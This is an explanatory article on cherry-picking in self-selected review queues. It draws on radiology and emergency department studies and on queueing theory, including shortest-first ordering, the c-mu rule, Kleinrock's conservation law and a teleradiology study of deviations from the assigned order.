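# Do reviewers who choose their own next case pick the easy ones?

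## How reviewers come to choose their own next case

Many people who review cases for a living pick their next one from a waiting list. A radiologist, the doctor who reads scans and writes a report on each, might start the afternoon with a dozen unread CT scans on her screen and choose which to open. Eleven are normal or nearly normal and take about three minutes each. The twelfth shows old surgery and several lesions to measure, and it takes half an hour. The two reading times come from *On Cherry-Picking the Easy Radiology Reads, Part 1* (2011), a Diagnostic Imaging column in which a radiologist complains that the quick scan and the slow one pay the same.

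A list of waiting cases like hers, from which the reviewer chooses the next one, is a self-selected queue. Cherry-picking means choosing cases because they are quick, easy or well paid for the effort, ahead of cases that are older or more urgent. Do reviewers cherry-pick when they can choose freely? How does it affect speed, waiting time for the hard cases and learning? And would people who supervise AI agents also cherry-pick from an agent-approval dashboard, a screen listing agents' actions or finished work that await a person's approval? The large field studies that bear on the first two questions come from hospitals, which record who took which case and when.

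### Who sets the order

Hospitals hand out cases in three main ways, which differ in what happens to a case the reviewer passes over.

An assigned list holds cases already allotted to one reviewer, who may still change the order. *Discretionary Task Ordering* (Ibanez, Clark and colleagues, 2018) examined 2.4 million radiological diagnoses made under this arrangement. Cases went at random into individual doctors' queues, and a doctor who took any case other than the first in the queue was deviating from the assigned order. In principle, a doctor who skips a hard scan still has to read it later.

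In a shared pool, several reviewers choose their next case from the same set, so a reviewer who skips a hard case may never see it again. Emergency departments often work this way. *Task Selection and Workload* (KC, Staats and colleagues, 2017), a draft of a study published later, describes a hospital where a triage nurse assessed each arriving patient and put the record into a common queue, which several doctors watched from their own terminals. *One at a Time?* (Hathaway, Kagan and Jones, 2026) examines five departments where a doctor claims a patient from an electronic tracking board with a single click.

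A shared pool also lets a reviewer avoid a case by waiting for someone else to take it. In Health Imaging's *How to prevent cherry picking on radiology worklists*, Elizabeth Bergey, a radiologist who heads a physician group, says that some radiologists search the whole list for the scans they want, while others see an unattractive scan at the top and slow down or look busy until a colleague takes it. She calls such a scan a "stopper case" and says that once somebody opens it, the next five are taken quickly. She concedes that it is hard to prove anyone was waiting.

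Under automatic hand-out, software decides who gets which case. Law, Terzic and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated Automatic Examination Assignment Reduces Radiologist Interruptions*, describe a cancer centre that switched to this arrangement from a shared pool, where radiologists picked scans by hand from a few large lists. The new software sorts unreported scans by the time of the patient's next appointment, then from oldest to newest, and assigns them in that order. The strictest version of automatic hand-out shows the reviewer only one case at a time. Kagan (2026), in *What's in a Queue?*, used this version in an online experiment where paid workers filled grocery orders. Each worker in one group saw only the current order and received the next in order of arrival.

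Many systems fall between these extremes. *LBA*, a 2021 paper on assigning patients to medical professionals, describes hospitals that control how many readers can see each scan and show urgent or overdue scans to a wider group. It dismisses both extremes as impractical, because showing every scan to everyone overloads the readers and showing each reader only one leaves them no autonomy. A commercial product that Radiology Today reported on in 2018 offers each scan first to the best-suited radiologist on duty, then to wider and wider circles of colleagues if that person cannot read it in time. Some departments automate specifically to stop cherry-picking, including one whose partly automated list was covered by the RSNA Daily Bulletin (2021).

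### What the list shows

A reviewer chooses a case from a line or two of text. In the departments that Hathaway and colleagues studied, the tracking board shows the patient's bed, name, age, gender and chief complaint, how acute the case is, and how long the patient has been there. Doctors in the hospital that KC and colleagues studied, using records from 2006 and 2007, saw less. They could see the triage nurse's grade of acuity but typically not the patient's age or gender. In both places, doctors mostly learn how much work a patient will be after they have taken on the patient and begun the examination.

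Radiologists choose from a list that shows the type of scan, how long it has waited and usually an urgency label. Experienced readers get more out of the list. According to Bergey, some hover over an entry, see that the referring doctor is an oncologist, and move on. When scans were on film, the thickness of the file was an even plainer cue. Diagnostic Imaging's *Cherry Picking Easy Radiology Reads Part 2*, a mock guide to the practice, advises readers to leave thick files alone because many old films mean a lot of comparing. No list shows the finding itself. A normal scan and a disastrous one of the same body part can look identical until someone opens them, so a reader can only pick what she expects to be easy. This is why researchers call the rule of starting with the case expected to take the least time "shortest expected processing time" (SEPT). Kagan removed the guesswork by showing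 on the list whether each job had one, three or ten items.

One might think the urgency label would settle the order anyway. It often can't. The remote radiologists in a study that Radiology Business reported on worked with four labels:

- routine, with no urgency;
- expedited, for scans of low medical urgency that hold something else up, such as a patient's discharge;
- stat, for acute conditions that do not threaten life;
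- hyperacute, for scans that need attention at once.

Roughly two-thirds of the scans were labeled stat, so a reader who followed the labels strictly could still have chosen freely within a very large group. The problem is worse in Diagnostic Imaging's *Addressing the Radiological Taffy Pull* (2022), where a radiologist works a weekend shift on which every case counts as stat.

### Four reasons for passing over the head of the list

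Suppose that a radiologist has just finished a head CT and that her list now looks like this (an invented example):

| Place | Scan | Label | Waiting | Expected reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chest CT, cancer follow-up | Routine | 95 min | 30 min |
| 2 | Knee MRI | Routine | 70 min | 12 min |
| 3 | Abdominal CT | Stat | 40 min | 10 min |
| 4 | Head CT | Stat | 15 min | 3 min |

She opens the head CT. The computer log now contains one deviation, and at least four explanations fit it.

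She may have gone by urgency, since the scan is stat and the two at the top are not. This is ordinary good practice. The emergency doctors in Hathaway and colleagues' study generally give priority to sicker patients and to those who have waited longer. Or she may be a neuroradiologist who chose the head scan because it fits her expertise. At the cancer centre that Law and colleagues describe, about 90 radiologists work in 20 specialised groups, and under the old system they chose cases by expertise and availability. She may also be grouping similar cases, expecting a second head scan to go faster while the first is fresh in her mind. Ibanez and colleagues call this batching and treat it as a separate motive from choosing short cases. (Hathaway and colleagues use "batching" to mean claiming several patients at once.) Finally, she may have chosen the scan because it takes three minutes.

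Reading cases out of order is cherry-picking only when the reviewer chooses them because they are easy. A department may well want its neuroradiologist to read the head scans and its urgent cases to be read early, so it would be foolish to discipline anyone just for reading out of order.

Pay has to be considered along with ease, because readers are often tempted by how much a case pays per minute. American payers price a doctor's work in relative value units (RVUs), which are meant to reflect the time, effort and skill a procedure takes. If two CT scans carry the same RVU and one takes three minutes while the other takes thirty, the quick one pays ten times as much per minute. A case's pay-to-workload ratio is its pay divided by the work it takes. Radiologists discuss this openly. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Reimbursement Advice Ignore the RVUs If You Can* recounts how a reader new to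 productivity pay asked online whether to go for many quick, low-value studies or fewer slow, expensive ones. Some of the replies named the scans to take, including emergency cases unlikely to have many findings.

Columns of this kind show that the temptation is familiar, but not how many readers give in to it, and several are jokes. In *Cherry picking*, a satirical editorial, Weiss (2008) announces that he will now read only the most lucrative abdominal scans. He also writes that more than 20 high-resolution chest CTs in a row left on the list are as reliable a marker of cherry picking by others as a DNA sample. The marker is less reliable than that, because the same backlog would build up if the chest specialists were out that afternoon and everybody else was sensibly leaving chest scans to them.

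### Why the rest of the list matters

To tell the four reasons apart, a researcher has to know which cases the reviewer could have opened when choosing (the choice set). For a shared pool, the researcher can rebuild this set from timestamps. If case *j* arrived at time *a* and somebody took it at time *p*, it was available at every time *t* with *a* ≤ *t* < *p*. Checking every case against this rule gives the list the reviewer chose from. KC and colleagues reconstructed the list of waiting patients this way for more than 90,000 emergency visits. For an assigned list, the researcher also needs to know whose queue each case was in.

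Urgency alone does not explain why the radiologist in the example opened the head CT, because the abdominal CT in her choice set was also stat and had waited longer. Expertise, grouping and ease remain possible reasons, and one choice is not enough to separate them. Researchers can separate them with thousands of choices, because the similar case is sometimes the slow one and the quick case sometimes lies outside the reader's specialty. In emergency departments, urgency is simpler to distinguish from ease. KC and colleagues count low-acuity patients as the easy ones, so a doctor who takes an easy patient ahead of a sicker one is not acting on urgency.

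The choice set is also needed because the deviation rate depends on the number of cases waiting. Suppose a reader always opens the shortest of *n* waiting cases, which are listed in random order with no ties in length. The shortest case is first on the list with probability 1/*n*, so the reader deviates with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*. That is half the time with two cases waiting and nine times out of ten with ten. Her preference for short cases is the same in both situations, but someone who looked only at the deviation rate would conclude that it was stronger when more cases were waiting.

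Counting only the deviations towards easier cases doesn't fully solve the problem. Kagan counts a choice as cherry-picking when the worker takes a job smaller than the oldest one waiting. Under the same assumptions, a worker who picked at random would do this with probability (*n* − 1)/2*n*, which is 25% with two jobs and 45% with ten. The raw rate therefore has to be compared with a baseline that depends on the length of the list. Ibanez and colleagues deal with this by including the size and variety of the queue in their statistical model, along with separate measures of the opportunity to take a shorter case and the opportunity to take a similar one.

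Workers who choose their own next job sometimes have only jobs of the same size to choose from. In the version of Kagan's experiment where workers chose freely, the list held jobs of different sizes in 3,379 of 4,200 choices (80%). The other 821 choices can't show which size workers prefer, and Kagan leaves them out when he analyses cherry-picking.

Even a perfect reconstruction of the list leaves out information that reached the doctor in other ways. Before the cancer centre automated its list, its radiologists received about 25 calls and emails a day asking for a particular scan to be read urgently. A radiologist who responds to a call by skipping to the ninth scan has a good reason, but a log that records only the list won't show it. If the scan happens to be short, the choice will look like cherry-picking.

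### Three ways to count the work

Throughput is the number of cases finished per unit of time, with easy and hard cases counted equally. If reader A finishes 20 three-minute scans in 75 minutes, her throughput is 16 scans an hour. Reader B, who finishes two half-hour scans in 60 minutes, has a throughput of 2 scans an hour.

Complexity-adjusted throughput accounts for how demanding the finished cases were. Reader A did 60 minutes' worth of expected work in 75 minutes and reader B did the same amount in 60, so B is ahead on this measure.

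The adjustment is only as accurate as its weights. RVUs are convenient because every billed case has them, and KC and colleagues use them as a second measure of a doctor's output. But adjusting by RVU would count the normal CT and the half-hour CT as equal work whenever they have the same value. It captures differences between types of case much better than differences within a type, which are mostly what the radiologists complain about.

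Turnaround time is the time from a case's arrival to the end of its review. A scan that arrives at 9:00, sits until 11:00 and then takes three minutes to read has a turnaround time of 123 minutes.

Nearly all of that time is spent waiting, as it is in real departments. At the cancer centre, before automation, the average turnaround for patients without an immediate appointment was 914 minutes, or more than fifteen hours. The order in which readers take cases can therefore matter much more to a patient than how fast they read.

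Emergency department studies use similar-sounding measures that start at different moments. In KC and colleagues' draft, service time runs from when a doctor picks up the patient until discharge, and averages 3.2 hours. Hathaway and colleagues measure length of stay, which begins when the patient arrives. If every doctor passes over a patient for two hours, that patient's length of stay increases by two hours, but the service time doesn't change.

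## What queueing theory says about taking easy cases first

Suppose a reviewer has five cases waiting, four that take 5 minutes each and one that takes 60, and no more arrive. She will finish them all in 80 minutes in any order. If she starts with the hard case, she finishes cases at 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80 minutes, a mean completion time of 70 minutes. If she leaves the hard case until last, she finishes cases at 5, 10, 15, 20 and 80 minutes, and the mean falls to 26 minutes.

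After one hour, a manager will count one finished case if the reviewer started with the hard one, and four if the reviewer left it until last. The reviewer has done 60 minutes' work either way, but in the easy-first order 40 of those minutes went to the hard case, which doesn't count until it is finished. After another 20 minutes, the count is five in either order.

Taking the easy cases first does shorten the average wait, though. Four people get their results an hour sooner, and one gets hers 20 minutes later. If an hour's delay does the same harm to all five, easy-first is the better order.

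### Why shortest-first gives the lowest mean

The general result goes back to Smith (1956), in *Various optimizers for single‐stage production*. For one worker with a fixed set of jobs, taking them from shortest to longest gives the lowest possible mean completion time. Potts and Strusevich (2009), in *Fifty Years of Scheduling*, prove it by swapping adjacent jobs. If a reviewer swaps a 60-minute case with the 5-minute case right after it, the short case finishes 60 minutes earlier, the long one finishes 5 minutes later, and no other completion time changes. The sum of the completion times falls by 55 minutes. Any order with a longer case directly ahead of a shorter one can be improved this way, so the best order runs from shortest to longest. With one hard 60-minute case followed by four 5-minute cases, moving the hard case to the end takes four swaps and lowers the sum from 350 minutes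 to 130.

The swap argument still works with expected times in place of known ones, and the result is the SEPT rule.

### A list that keeps filling up

In practice, new cases arrive while the reviewer is working. The standard model has one reviewer and cases that arrive at random but at a steady average rate (Poisson arrivals). The reviewer finishes each case before starting another, which makes the queue "non-preemptive". Cobham (1954), in *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems*, derived the average wait in such a queue when some classes of case have priority over others. *Machine Repair as a Priority Waiting-Line Problem* then applied his formulas to a repair shop that takes the shortest jobs first.

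Suppose a reviewer receives 6 easy cases per hour, each taking exactly 5 minutes, and 0.4 hard cases per hour, each taking exactly 60 minutes. The easy cases need 30 minutes of work per hour and the hard ones need 24, so her load, the share of her time that arriving work takes up, is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The derivation below follows Virtamo's lecture notes, *Priority queues*.

A new case first has to wait for whatever the reviewer is doing to end. Half the time she is on an easy case with 2.5 minutes left on average, 40% of the time she is on a hard case with 30 minutes left, and 10% of the time she is free. The average remaining time is

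*R* = 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 30 = 13.25 minutes.

Under easy-first, a new easy case also waits for the easy cases already on the list. If the average easy wait is *W*₁, the number of easy cases waiting is on average the arrival rate times *W*₁ (Little's law). The time needed to clear them is that number times 5 minutes, which equals the easy load *ρ*₁ times *W*₁. So

*W*₁ = *R* + *ρ*₁*W*₁, and hence *W*₁ = *R* / (1 − *ρ*₁) = 13.25 / 0.5 = 26.5 minutes.

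A hard case has more to wait for. Besides the case in progress, the easy cases on the list and any older hard cases, it has to let through every easy case that arrives while it waits. The newcomers add *ρ*₁*W*₂, where *W*₂ is the average hard wait:

*W*₂ = *R* + *ρ*₁*W*₁ + *ρ*₂*W*₂ + *ρ*₁*W*₂, so *W*₂ = *R* / [(1 − *ρ*₁)(1 − *ρ*₁ − *ρ*₂)] = 13.25 / (0.5 × 0.1) = 265 minutes.

That is about 4.4 hours. If she took cases in order of arrival, everyone would wait an average of *R* / (1 − 0.9) = 132.5 minutes, or 2.2 hours. The table also includes a policy of always taking hard cases first.

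| Order | Easy wait | Hard wait | Mean wait, all cases | Review work on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy first | 27 min | 4.4 h | 41 min | 1.99 h |
| Order of arrival | 2.2 h | 2.2 h | 2.2 h | 1.99 h |
| Hard first | 3.7 h | 22 min | 3.5 h | 1.99 h |

Taking easy cases first cuts the mean wait by more than two-thirds but doubles the wait for hard cases. The doubling has little effect on the mean because only one case in sixteen is hard.

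### What no order can change

The last column of the table is an instance of a theorem that Kleinrock (1965), in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*, proved. If each class's average wait is multiplied by its load, the sum is the same under every order in a broad class:

- easy first: 0.5 × 0.44 h + 0.4 × 4.42 h = 1.99 h;
- order of arrival: 0.9 × 2.21 h = 1.99 h.

The sum is the hours of review work on the list. If the reviewer takes cases in order of arrival, the list holds on average 13.3 easy cases and 0.9 hard ones. If she takes easy cases first, it holds on average 2.7 easy cases and 1.8 hard ones. The second list is less than a third as long but would take her just as long to clear, so a head of department glancing at it would wrongly think she had nearly caught up.

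Dijkstra's *On Kleinrock's Theorem* (1982) showed that the theorem can be proved for a single server with one swap. If a 60-minute case trades places with the 5-minute case behind it, the hard case waits 5 minutes longer and the easy case waits 60 minutes less. When each wait is weighted by the length of the case, the swap adds 5 × 60 = 300 and subtracts 60 × 5 = 300, so the weighted sum doesn't change.

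So the reviewer can only move waiting from one class to another, at a rate set by the ratio of their review times. Here, each extra hour that a hard case waits reduces the total wait among easy cases by twelve hours. That trade is well worth making if an hour of waiting is equally bad for everyone.

Long-run throughput does not change either. As long as the load is below 1, every case eventually gets reviewed, so cases leave at the same rate they arrive, 6.4 per hour. The reviewer is free 10% of the time whatever the order. A department that switched to easy-first would briefly finish more cases per hour while it cleared its backlog of easy ones, then return to its old rate.

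### When there is more work than time

When reviewers take easy cases first, how long a hard case waits depends heavily on how many easy cases arrive. The next table keeps hard arrivals at 0.4 an hour and changes only the rate of easy arrivals.

| Easy arrivals per hour | Load | Easy wait, easy first | Hard wait, easy first | Wait in order of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 0.80 | 22 min | 1.8 h | 1.1 h |
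| 6.0 | 0.90 | 27 min | 4.4 h | 2.2 h |
| 6.6 | 0.95 | 30 min | 9.9 h | 4.5 h |
| 8.4 | 1.10 | 36 min | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Going from 6 to 6.6 easy cases an hour adds about three minutes to the wait for easy cases and more than five hours to the wait for hard ones, so someone tracking only the easy cases would barely notice the change.

At 8.4 easy arrivals an hour, the work that comes in each hour takes 66 minutes. Easy cases take 42 of the reviewer's 60 minutes, and she still gets to them promptly. They wait 36 minutes because she is now always busy, with an average of 10.75 minutes left on the case in hand. The remaining 18 minutes of each hour are enough for 0.3 of a hard case, but 0.4 arrive. The hard backlog therefore grows by one case every ten hours for as long as the overload lasts. Virtamo states more generally that once the load passes 1, the queues below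 some priority level grow without bound.

If she started with an empty list, then after 40 working hours she would have about four hard cases waiting, and a hard case arriving then would wait about 13 hours. If she worked in order of arrival instead, the backlog would contain the same four hours of work, but it would consist of about 32 cases, nearly all of them easy, and a new case of either kind would wait about four hours.

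Overload is also the only situation in which easy-first permanently raises throughput. The reviewer finishes 8.7 cases an hour under easy-first and 8.0 in order of arrival. She does the same amount of work per hour in both, and the extra 0.7 comes from leaving more of the hard cases undone. A study that counts finished cases in a chronically overloaded department could therefore find a lasting gain even though nobody worked faster.

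### When the hard case should go first

Shortest-first is the right rule when an hour's delay does the same harm to every case. If the harm differs, the swap argument needs to weight each case by *c*, the harm done by each hour it waits. Swapping two neighbours delays one by the other's review time, so the reviewer should first take the case with the larger *c* divided by expected review time. Queueing theorists write one divided by the expected time as *μ*, so the index becomes *c* × *μ* and the rule is called the c-mu rule. The version for a fixed set of jobs is also Smith's. *An asymptotic optimality result for the multiclass queue with finite buffers* (2014) credits Smith, along with Cox and Smith, with the observation that the rule is exactly optimal for limiting the harm from waiting in a queue. *Delay and Power-Optimal Control in Multi-Class Queueing Systems* (2011) states the rule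 for the non-preemptive queue used above.

In the five-case example, an hour's delay might cause 1 unit of harm for each easy case and 30 for the hard one, perhaps because the hard case is a cancer scan on which treatment depends. The index is then 1/5 = 0.2 per minute for an easy case and 30/60 = 0.5 for the hard one, so the hard case should go first. Counting the harm from delay until the reviewer finishes each case, the total is 34.8 units if she takes the hard case first and 40.8 if she takes it last, even though the mean completion time is 70 minutes with the hard case first and 26 with it last.

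The gap is larger in the steady queue, where easy-first has by far the lowest mean wait but does the most harm. At these rates of harm and a load of 0.9, waiting causes about 56 units of harm an hour under easy-first, 40 in order of arrival and 27 under hard-first.

A hard case takes twelve times as long to review as an easy one, so taking easy cases first is better only if delaying a hard case does less than twelve times as much harm as delaying an easy one for the same time. At exactly twelve, every order gives the same total harm, and above twelve, easy-first is worse. The tie follows from the conservation law, because when harm from delay is proportional to review time, total harm is proportional to the load-weighted sum of waits, which is the same in every order.

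Queueing theory doesn't establish whether delaying hard cases usually does enough extra harm to justify taking them first, and the answer will vary by setting. In an emergency department, an easy, low-acuity patient takes less time to treat, which favors going first, but is also harmed less by waiting, which favors going later. In radiology, a scan often takes long to read because there is a lot wrong with the patient, which is a reason to doubt that delay harms all patients equally. A radiologist who chooses scans by pay per minute uses the same formula, but she divides her fee by the reading time instead of dividing the harm from delay by it, and there is no reason to expect the fee to match that harm.

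### Costs that rise while the case waits

The c-mu rule assumes that the tenth hour of waiting does as much harm as the first. In 1995, Van Mieghem proposed a generalised version for harm that increases the longer a case waits. Li, Gurushankar and colleagues describe this version and try to improve on it in *Improving Upon the generalized $c\mu$ rule* (2025). The reviewer ranks cases by the hourly harm of delay at their current age, still divided by expected review time. If that hourly harm grows in proportion to the time already waited, and at the same rate for every case, a 60-minute case outranks a 5-minute case once it has waited more than twelve times as long. For example, a hard case that has waited over two hours goes ahead of an easy one that has waited 10 minutes. Hard cases still wait longer, but newly arrived easy cases can't overtake them indefinitely.

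This rule works badly when jobs have deadlines. Li and colleagues give the example of two kinds of job that take equally long on average. Delaying one kind costs a constant amount per hour, while delaying the other costs nothing until its deadline and a great deal afterwards. The generalised rule uses only the current cost of delay, so it gives the deadline jobs priority only once they are late. Their alternative uses the cost expected somewhat later, and the busier the system, the further ahead that time is set. It did better than the existing rules in their simulations, but they assume that the worker can drop a job halfway and come back to it, which few radiologists would want to do. The example fits a scan that holds up a patient's afternoon discharge. Delaying the scan does no harm at noon, but a reader who leaves it until the delay does harm will read it too late.

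### When nobody knows which cases are hard

The results so far assume that the reviewer knows which cases are easy. In *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024) study queues where a prediction model sorts the cases and sometimes gets them wrong. Their main example is content moderation, where a platform assigns flagged posts at random to human reviewers and a classifier predicts each post's type. Treating the predictions as correct leads to a worse order than necessary. Their rule corrects each predicted class for the classifier's known error rates, and they prove that it is close to the best possible when the load approaches 1.

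Mistakes about which cases are easy can change the order in which the rule takes them. Suppose the delay costs are 1 and 30, as before, and one in ten cases that look like 5-minute cases turns out to be a 60-minute case. The expected time of an easy-looking case is then 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 60 = 10.5 minutes, and its expected delay cost is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9. Dividing cost by time gives an index of 0.37 per minute, compared with 0.2 for a case that is certain to be easy. The rule therefore puts the doubtful case first because it might be serious, while a reviewer who wants to finish a case quickly would prefer the certain one.

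### What the models leave out

According to Dijkstra, the conservation law assumes that no server idles while a case waits, that the choice of order affects neither arrivals nor service times, and that nobody interrupts a case. Reviewers who choose their own cases can violate the first two assumptions.

Choosing takes time, and Ibanez and colleagues looked for this delay among radiologists. If the reviewer in the example spends half a minute scanning the list before each case, her load rises from 0.90 to 0.95, and the wait for hard cases when she takes easy ones first rises from 4.4 hours to nearly 11. The mean wait is 69 minutes, still below the 132 minutes if she took cases in order of arrival without scanning. If she spends a full minute, her load passes 1 and the backlog of hard cases grows without limit. These figures are for a busy reviewer, and one with plenty of slack could browse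 without adding much to the waits.

Learning also makes review times depend on past choices. In the models, a hard case always takes 60 minutes, but reviewers who do many of them may become faster than those who leave them to colleagues. Near capacity, faster reviews can shorten waits a lot. If practice cut the review time for hard cases from 60 minutes to 50, their average wait under easy-first would fall from 4.4 hours to 1.9.

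With several reviewers, the argument for shortest-first weakens for a different reason, which is that the order of cases now affects when they are all finished. Shortest-first still gives the lowest mean completion time for a fixed set of cases and equally fast reviewers, a result that Potts and Strusevich trace to a 1967 book by Conway and others. *Turnpike Heuristics for Stochastic Scheduling and Control of Queueing Networks* reports that when review times are uncertain and delay costs differ, ranking cases by delay cost divided by expected time is nearly optimal. If two reviewers share the original five cases and take the easy ones first, the mean completion time is 20 minutes and the last case is done at 70. If one of them starts on the hard case at once while the other clears the easy ones, everything is done at 60, ten minutes earlier, and the mean rises by only two minutes, to 22.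 Dijkstra gives a three-job example to show that the conservation law can also fail with two servers.

All of this assumes that somebody takes the hard case when the easy ones run out. In a shared pool, both reviewers might clear the easy cases by minute 10 and then do other things until one of them takes the hard case. Every minute they wait delays that case by a minute and wastes two minutes of reviewing time. Bergey's radiologists do this when they slow down until a colleague takes the "stopper case". A priority model leaves out this delay because its servers never avoid a waiting case.

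### Cases that come back

Finished cases sometimes return, because the reviewer missed something or because the submitter fixed one problem and created another. If one easy case in five comes back after every pass, the average easy case needs 1.25 passes and takes 6.25 minutes. That alone raises the load in the example from 0.9 to 1.025, so the backlog of hard cases grows without limit. This happens once the return rate reaches one in six. A reviewer who rushes easy cases and makes mistakes can therefore look productive while making hard cases wait longer.

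When cases can return, it is still optimal to give each class a fixed rank if the delay cost per hour is constant and the chance of return is fixed. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) attributes this classic result to Klimov. In Klimov's queue, as *The Gittins Policy in the M/G/1 Queue* (2021) describes it, a returning job reappears immediately, possibly as a job of a different class. *Flow Shop Scheduling with Stochastic Reentry* (von Aspern, Buld and Pinedo, 2026) proves a similar result for factory jobs that must pass through a whole production line an unknown number of times, with every operation taking equally long. Simple fixed priorities minimise the expected total completion time under certain distributions of the number of passes, including the one where the chance of another pass is always the same.

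Taking easy cases first is not always best when returning cases come back after a delay. Feng, Hu and Kuang (2025), in *Prioritizing Recurrent Services*, compare two classes of jobs that differ in how likely they are to return and how soon. They call the class that returns less often the smaller one, since its jobs need less work in total, and they multiply the chance of return by the speed of return to get an "effective return rate". The smaller class should always go first if its effective rate is lower than or equal to the other's. If its rate is higher, no fixed priority is optimal. In their numerical experiments, the best policy favours the smaller class while the backlog is large and switches to the other as the backlog shrinks. Their example is a support desk where installation customers seldom call again, but do so within hours if they do, while subscription customers nearly always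 call again, weeks later. When few customers are waiting, it can be better to serve a subscription customer first, because that customer's next call is weeks away.

Ignoring this makes a modest difference in some of the paper's examples and a substantial one in others. With return chances of 20% and 80%, always favouring the smaller class was up to 7% worse than the optimum, and always favouring the larger one was up to 16% worse, depending on how quickly the larger class's jobs came back. The model has no new arrivals, and both classes take equally long per visit. It is relevant to ordering cases by how likely they are to return soon, but much less to whether a five-minute case should go ahead of an hour-long one.

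## Radiologists who reorder their assigned lists

*Discretionary Task Ordering*, a 2018 *Management Science* study of 2.4 million radiological diagnoses, found that doctors favoured short cases and cases similar to the one they had just read. But they took longer over a case when they took it out of order, and the slowdown was greatest when they had picked the shortest case on the list. This contradicts the assumption in basic queueing models that the order of cases doesn't change how long each one takes to read.

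### The firm and its lists

The readings come from a teleradiology company, whose doctors read scans that hospitals send them electronically. Clark, Huckman and Staats (2013), in *Learning from Customers*, describe what appears to be the same company under the name OutsourceCo. Between July 2005 and December 2007, 97 of its radiologists read 2,766,209 cases for 1,431 customers. Ibanez and colleagues' models use about 2.4 million readings, so they may cover a slightly different number of doctors. CT scans made up 84% of the work and ultrasound another 10%.

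An assistant assigned each incoming case to one radiologist, who had to be on duty, trained for that kind of scan, licensed in the patient's state and on the staff of the hospital that sent it. The assistant chose among those who qualified mainly by how much work each already had, and not by the type of scan, so a fast reader got more cases but not easier ones. Clark and colleagues therefore treat the assignment as random. The training requirement excluded few radiologists, since 94% of them read scans of at least ten of the eleven body areas.

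Quartz's *Giving employees flexibility is all the rage* (2017), an article on the working paper, reports that the company had an implicit policy that doctors should work in the order assigned, and that they departed from it more than 42% of the time. That rate alone is little evidence of whether they chose easier cases, because it depends on how long the lists were.

### What counts as reading time

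The company's log recorded when each case arrived and when the doctor finished it, but not when she started. Clark and colleagues therefore measured reading time from the end of one case to the end of the next. They treated any gap of more than 30 minutes as a break between shifts.

This measure of reading time includes everything a doctor does between two reports. If she spends 20 seconds looking down the list before opening a scan, those 20 seconds count towards that scan's reading time. The researchers can therefore detect the time that choosing adds, but they can't separate it from slower reading or breaks.

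Coffee breaks could distort the result if doctors tended to pick an easy case after one. The basic estimate of the slowdown changes little with the cutoff for a break, staying between 8.3% and 9.5% for cutoffs from 20 minutes to eight hours. But pauses shorter than 20 minutes remain in the data under every cutoff.

### Separating the choice from the case

Simply comparing reading times would be misleading. Doctors deviate from the assigned order to reach short scans, so the readings that follow a deviation would tend to be quick even if deviating wasted time. In the study's *Online Appendix*, Ibanez, Clark and colleagues adjust for differences between readings as far as they can with the log's data. Their model of reading time controls for the scan's technology, body part and number of images, the individual doctor, the day of the week, the year, the length and variety of the list, and how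 far the doctor is into her shift.

The log doesn't record every reason for deviating. A radiologist might read a case out of order when she feels alert, or when something in the request suggests the case is simple. Her alertness or the simplicity of the case, rather than the deviation, would then explain why she read it quickly.

Random assignment offers a way around this. Suppose a radiologist has the same kind of abdominal CT second on her list on two mornings. On Monday, a quick head CT is first, and she reads the two scans in order. On Tuesday, a long spine MRI is first, so she deviates from the list by skipping it and reading the abdominal CT. The radiologist and the kind of scan are the same on both days, and she deviates on Tuesday because the assistant happened to put the MRI first. The average difference in reading time for the abdominal CT over many such pairs is the effect of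 deviating.

A variable that changes the decision but has no other route to the outcome is called an instrument. The study has three: the opportunity to take a shorter case, the opportunity to take a similar one, and the type of case at the head of the list. The authors estimate two equations together:

- the chance of deviating depends on the three instruments, the length and variety of the list, the doctor's experience, and unrecorded influences *u*;
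- the logarithm of reading time depends on whether the doctor deviated, the kind of case she picked, the other characteristics above, and unrecorded influences *e*.

The model also estimates the correlation between *u* and *e*. This would be negative if doctors deviated mainly when they felt sharp, because they would also work faster at those times. The estimate is about −0.04, so a comparison that ignored the correlation would have slightly underestimated the slowdown.

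The instruments are good but not perfect, because the company's assistant decided what arrived on a list but the doctor's earlier choices decided what was left on it. If a radiologist has been skipping a spine MRI all morning because she is tired, the MRI's place at the head of her list is related to how fast she is reading. The terms for individual doctors remove stable differences between people, but not temporary changes such as tiredness. A long scan at the head of the list might also make her hurry or distract her while she reads something else.

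### When doctors left the order

After accounting for the length of the list, doctors deviated from the assigned order more often when the list offered a shorter case than the first one or a case like the one they had just finished. In the simplest version of the model, the increases were 2.8 and 1.5 percentage points per unit of opportunity, respectively. Ibanez and colleagues don't define the units in the appendix, so the direction of these effects is easier to interpret than their size.

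Radiologists also deviated more from the assigned order when their lists were longer or more varied, though longer lists lead to some extra deviation even when a doctor's preferences stay the same.

Once the model allowed for the type of scan, the number of images in a scan had no clear relation to whether doctors deviated from their assigned order. This suggests that doctors chose by type and didn't manage to pick out the scans with fewer images within each type. But the full model accounts for only 13% of the variation in whether doctors deviated, so most of their reasons remain unknown. None of the models in the appendix includes an urgency label, so urgency may explain some of the deviations.

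Radiologists deviated from their assigned order more often as they gained experience. The rate rose by an estimated 7.8 percentage points, nearly a fifth of the average, for each unit of experience, which appears to be a year at the firm. The model has a separate term for each doctor, so the estimate measures how the same people changed over time. It can't be explained by the firm keeping radiologists who like to choose.

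### How much slower they read

When the model also includes a doctor's past deviations, the coefficient for deviating is 0.0872. Because the model predicts the natural logarithm of reading time, deviating multiplies reading time by *e*^0.0872, or 1.091. This is a 9.1% increase, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 12%.

This figure applies to a doctor with no experience at the firm who picks a case that is neither the shortest on the list nor similar to the previous one. Picking the shortest case adds two coefficients, 0.0161 for reading the shortest case and 0.0374 for deviating from the list order to do so, which brings the total to 0.1407, or 15.1%. The table converts the other combinations in the same way. Each figure compares reading time with that of a similar scan that was at the head of the list and was neither the shortest nor like the previous case.

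| What the doctor reads next | Change in reading time | With a term for each hospital |
|---|---|---|
| First case, similar to the last one | −1.0% | −1.1% |
| First case, also the shortest | +1.6% | +1.4% |
| Out of order, similar to the last one | +6.2% | +2.4% |
| Out of order, neither similar nor shortest | +9.1% | +5.0% |
| Out of order, the shortest | +15.1% | +11.3% |

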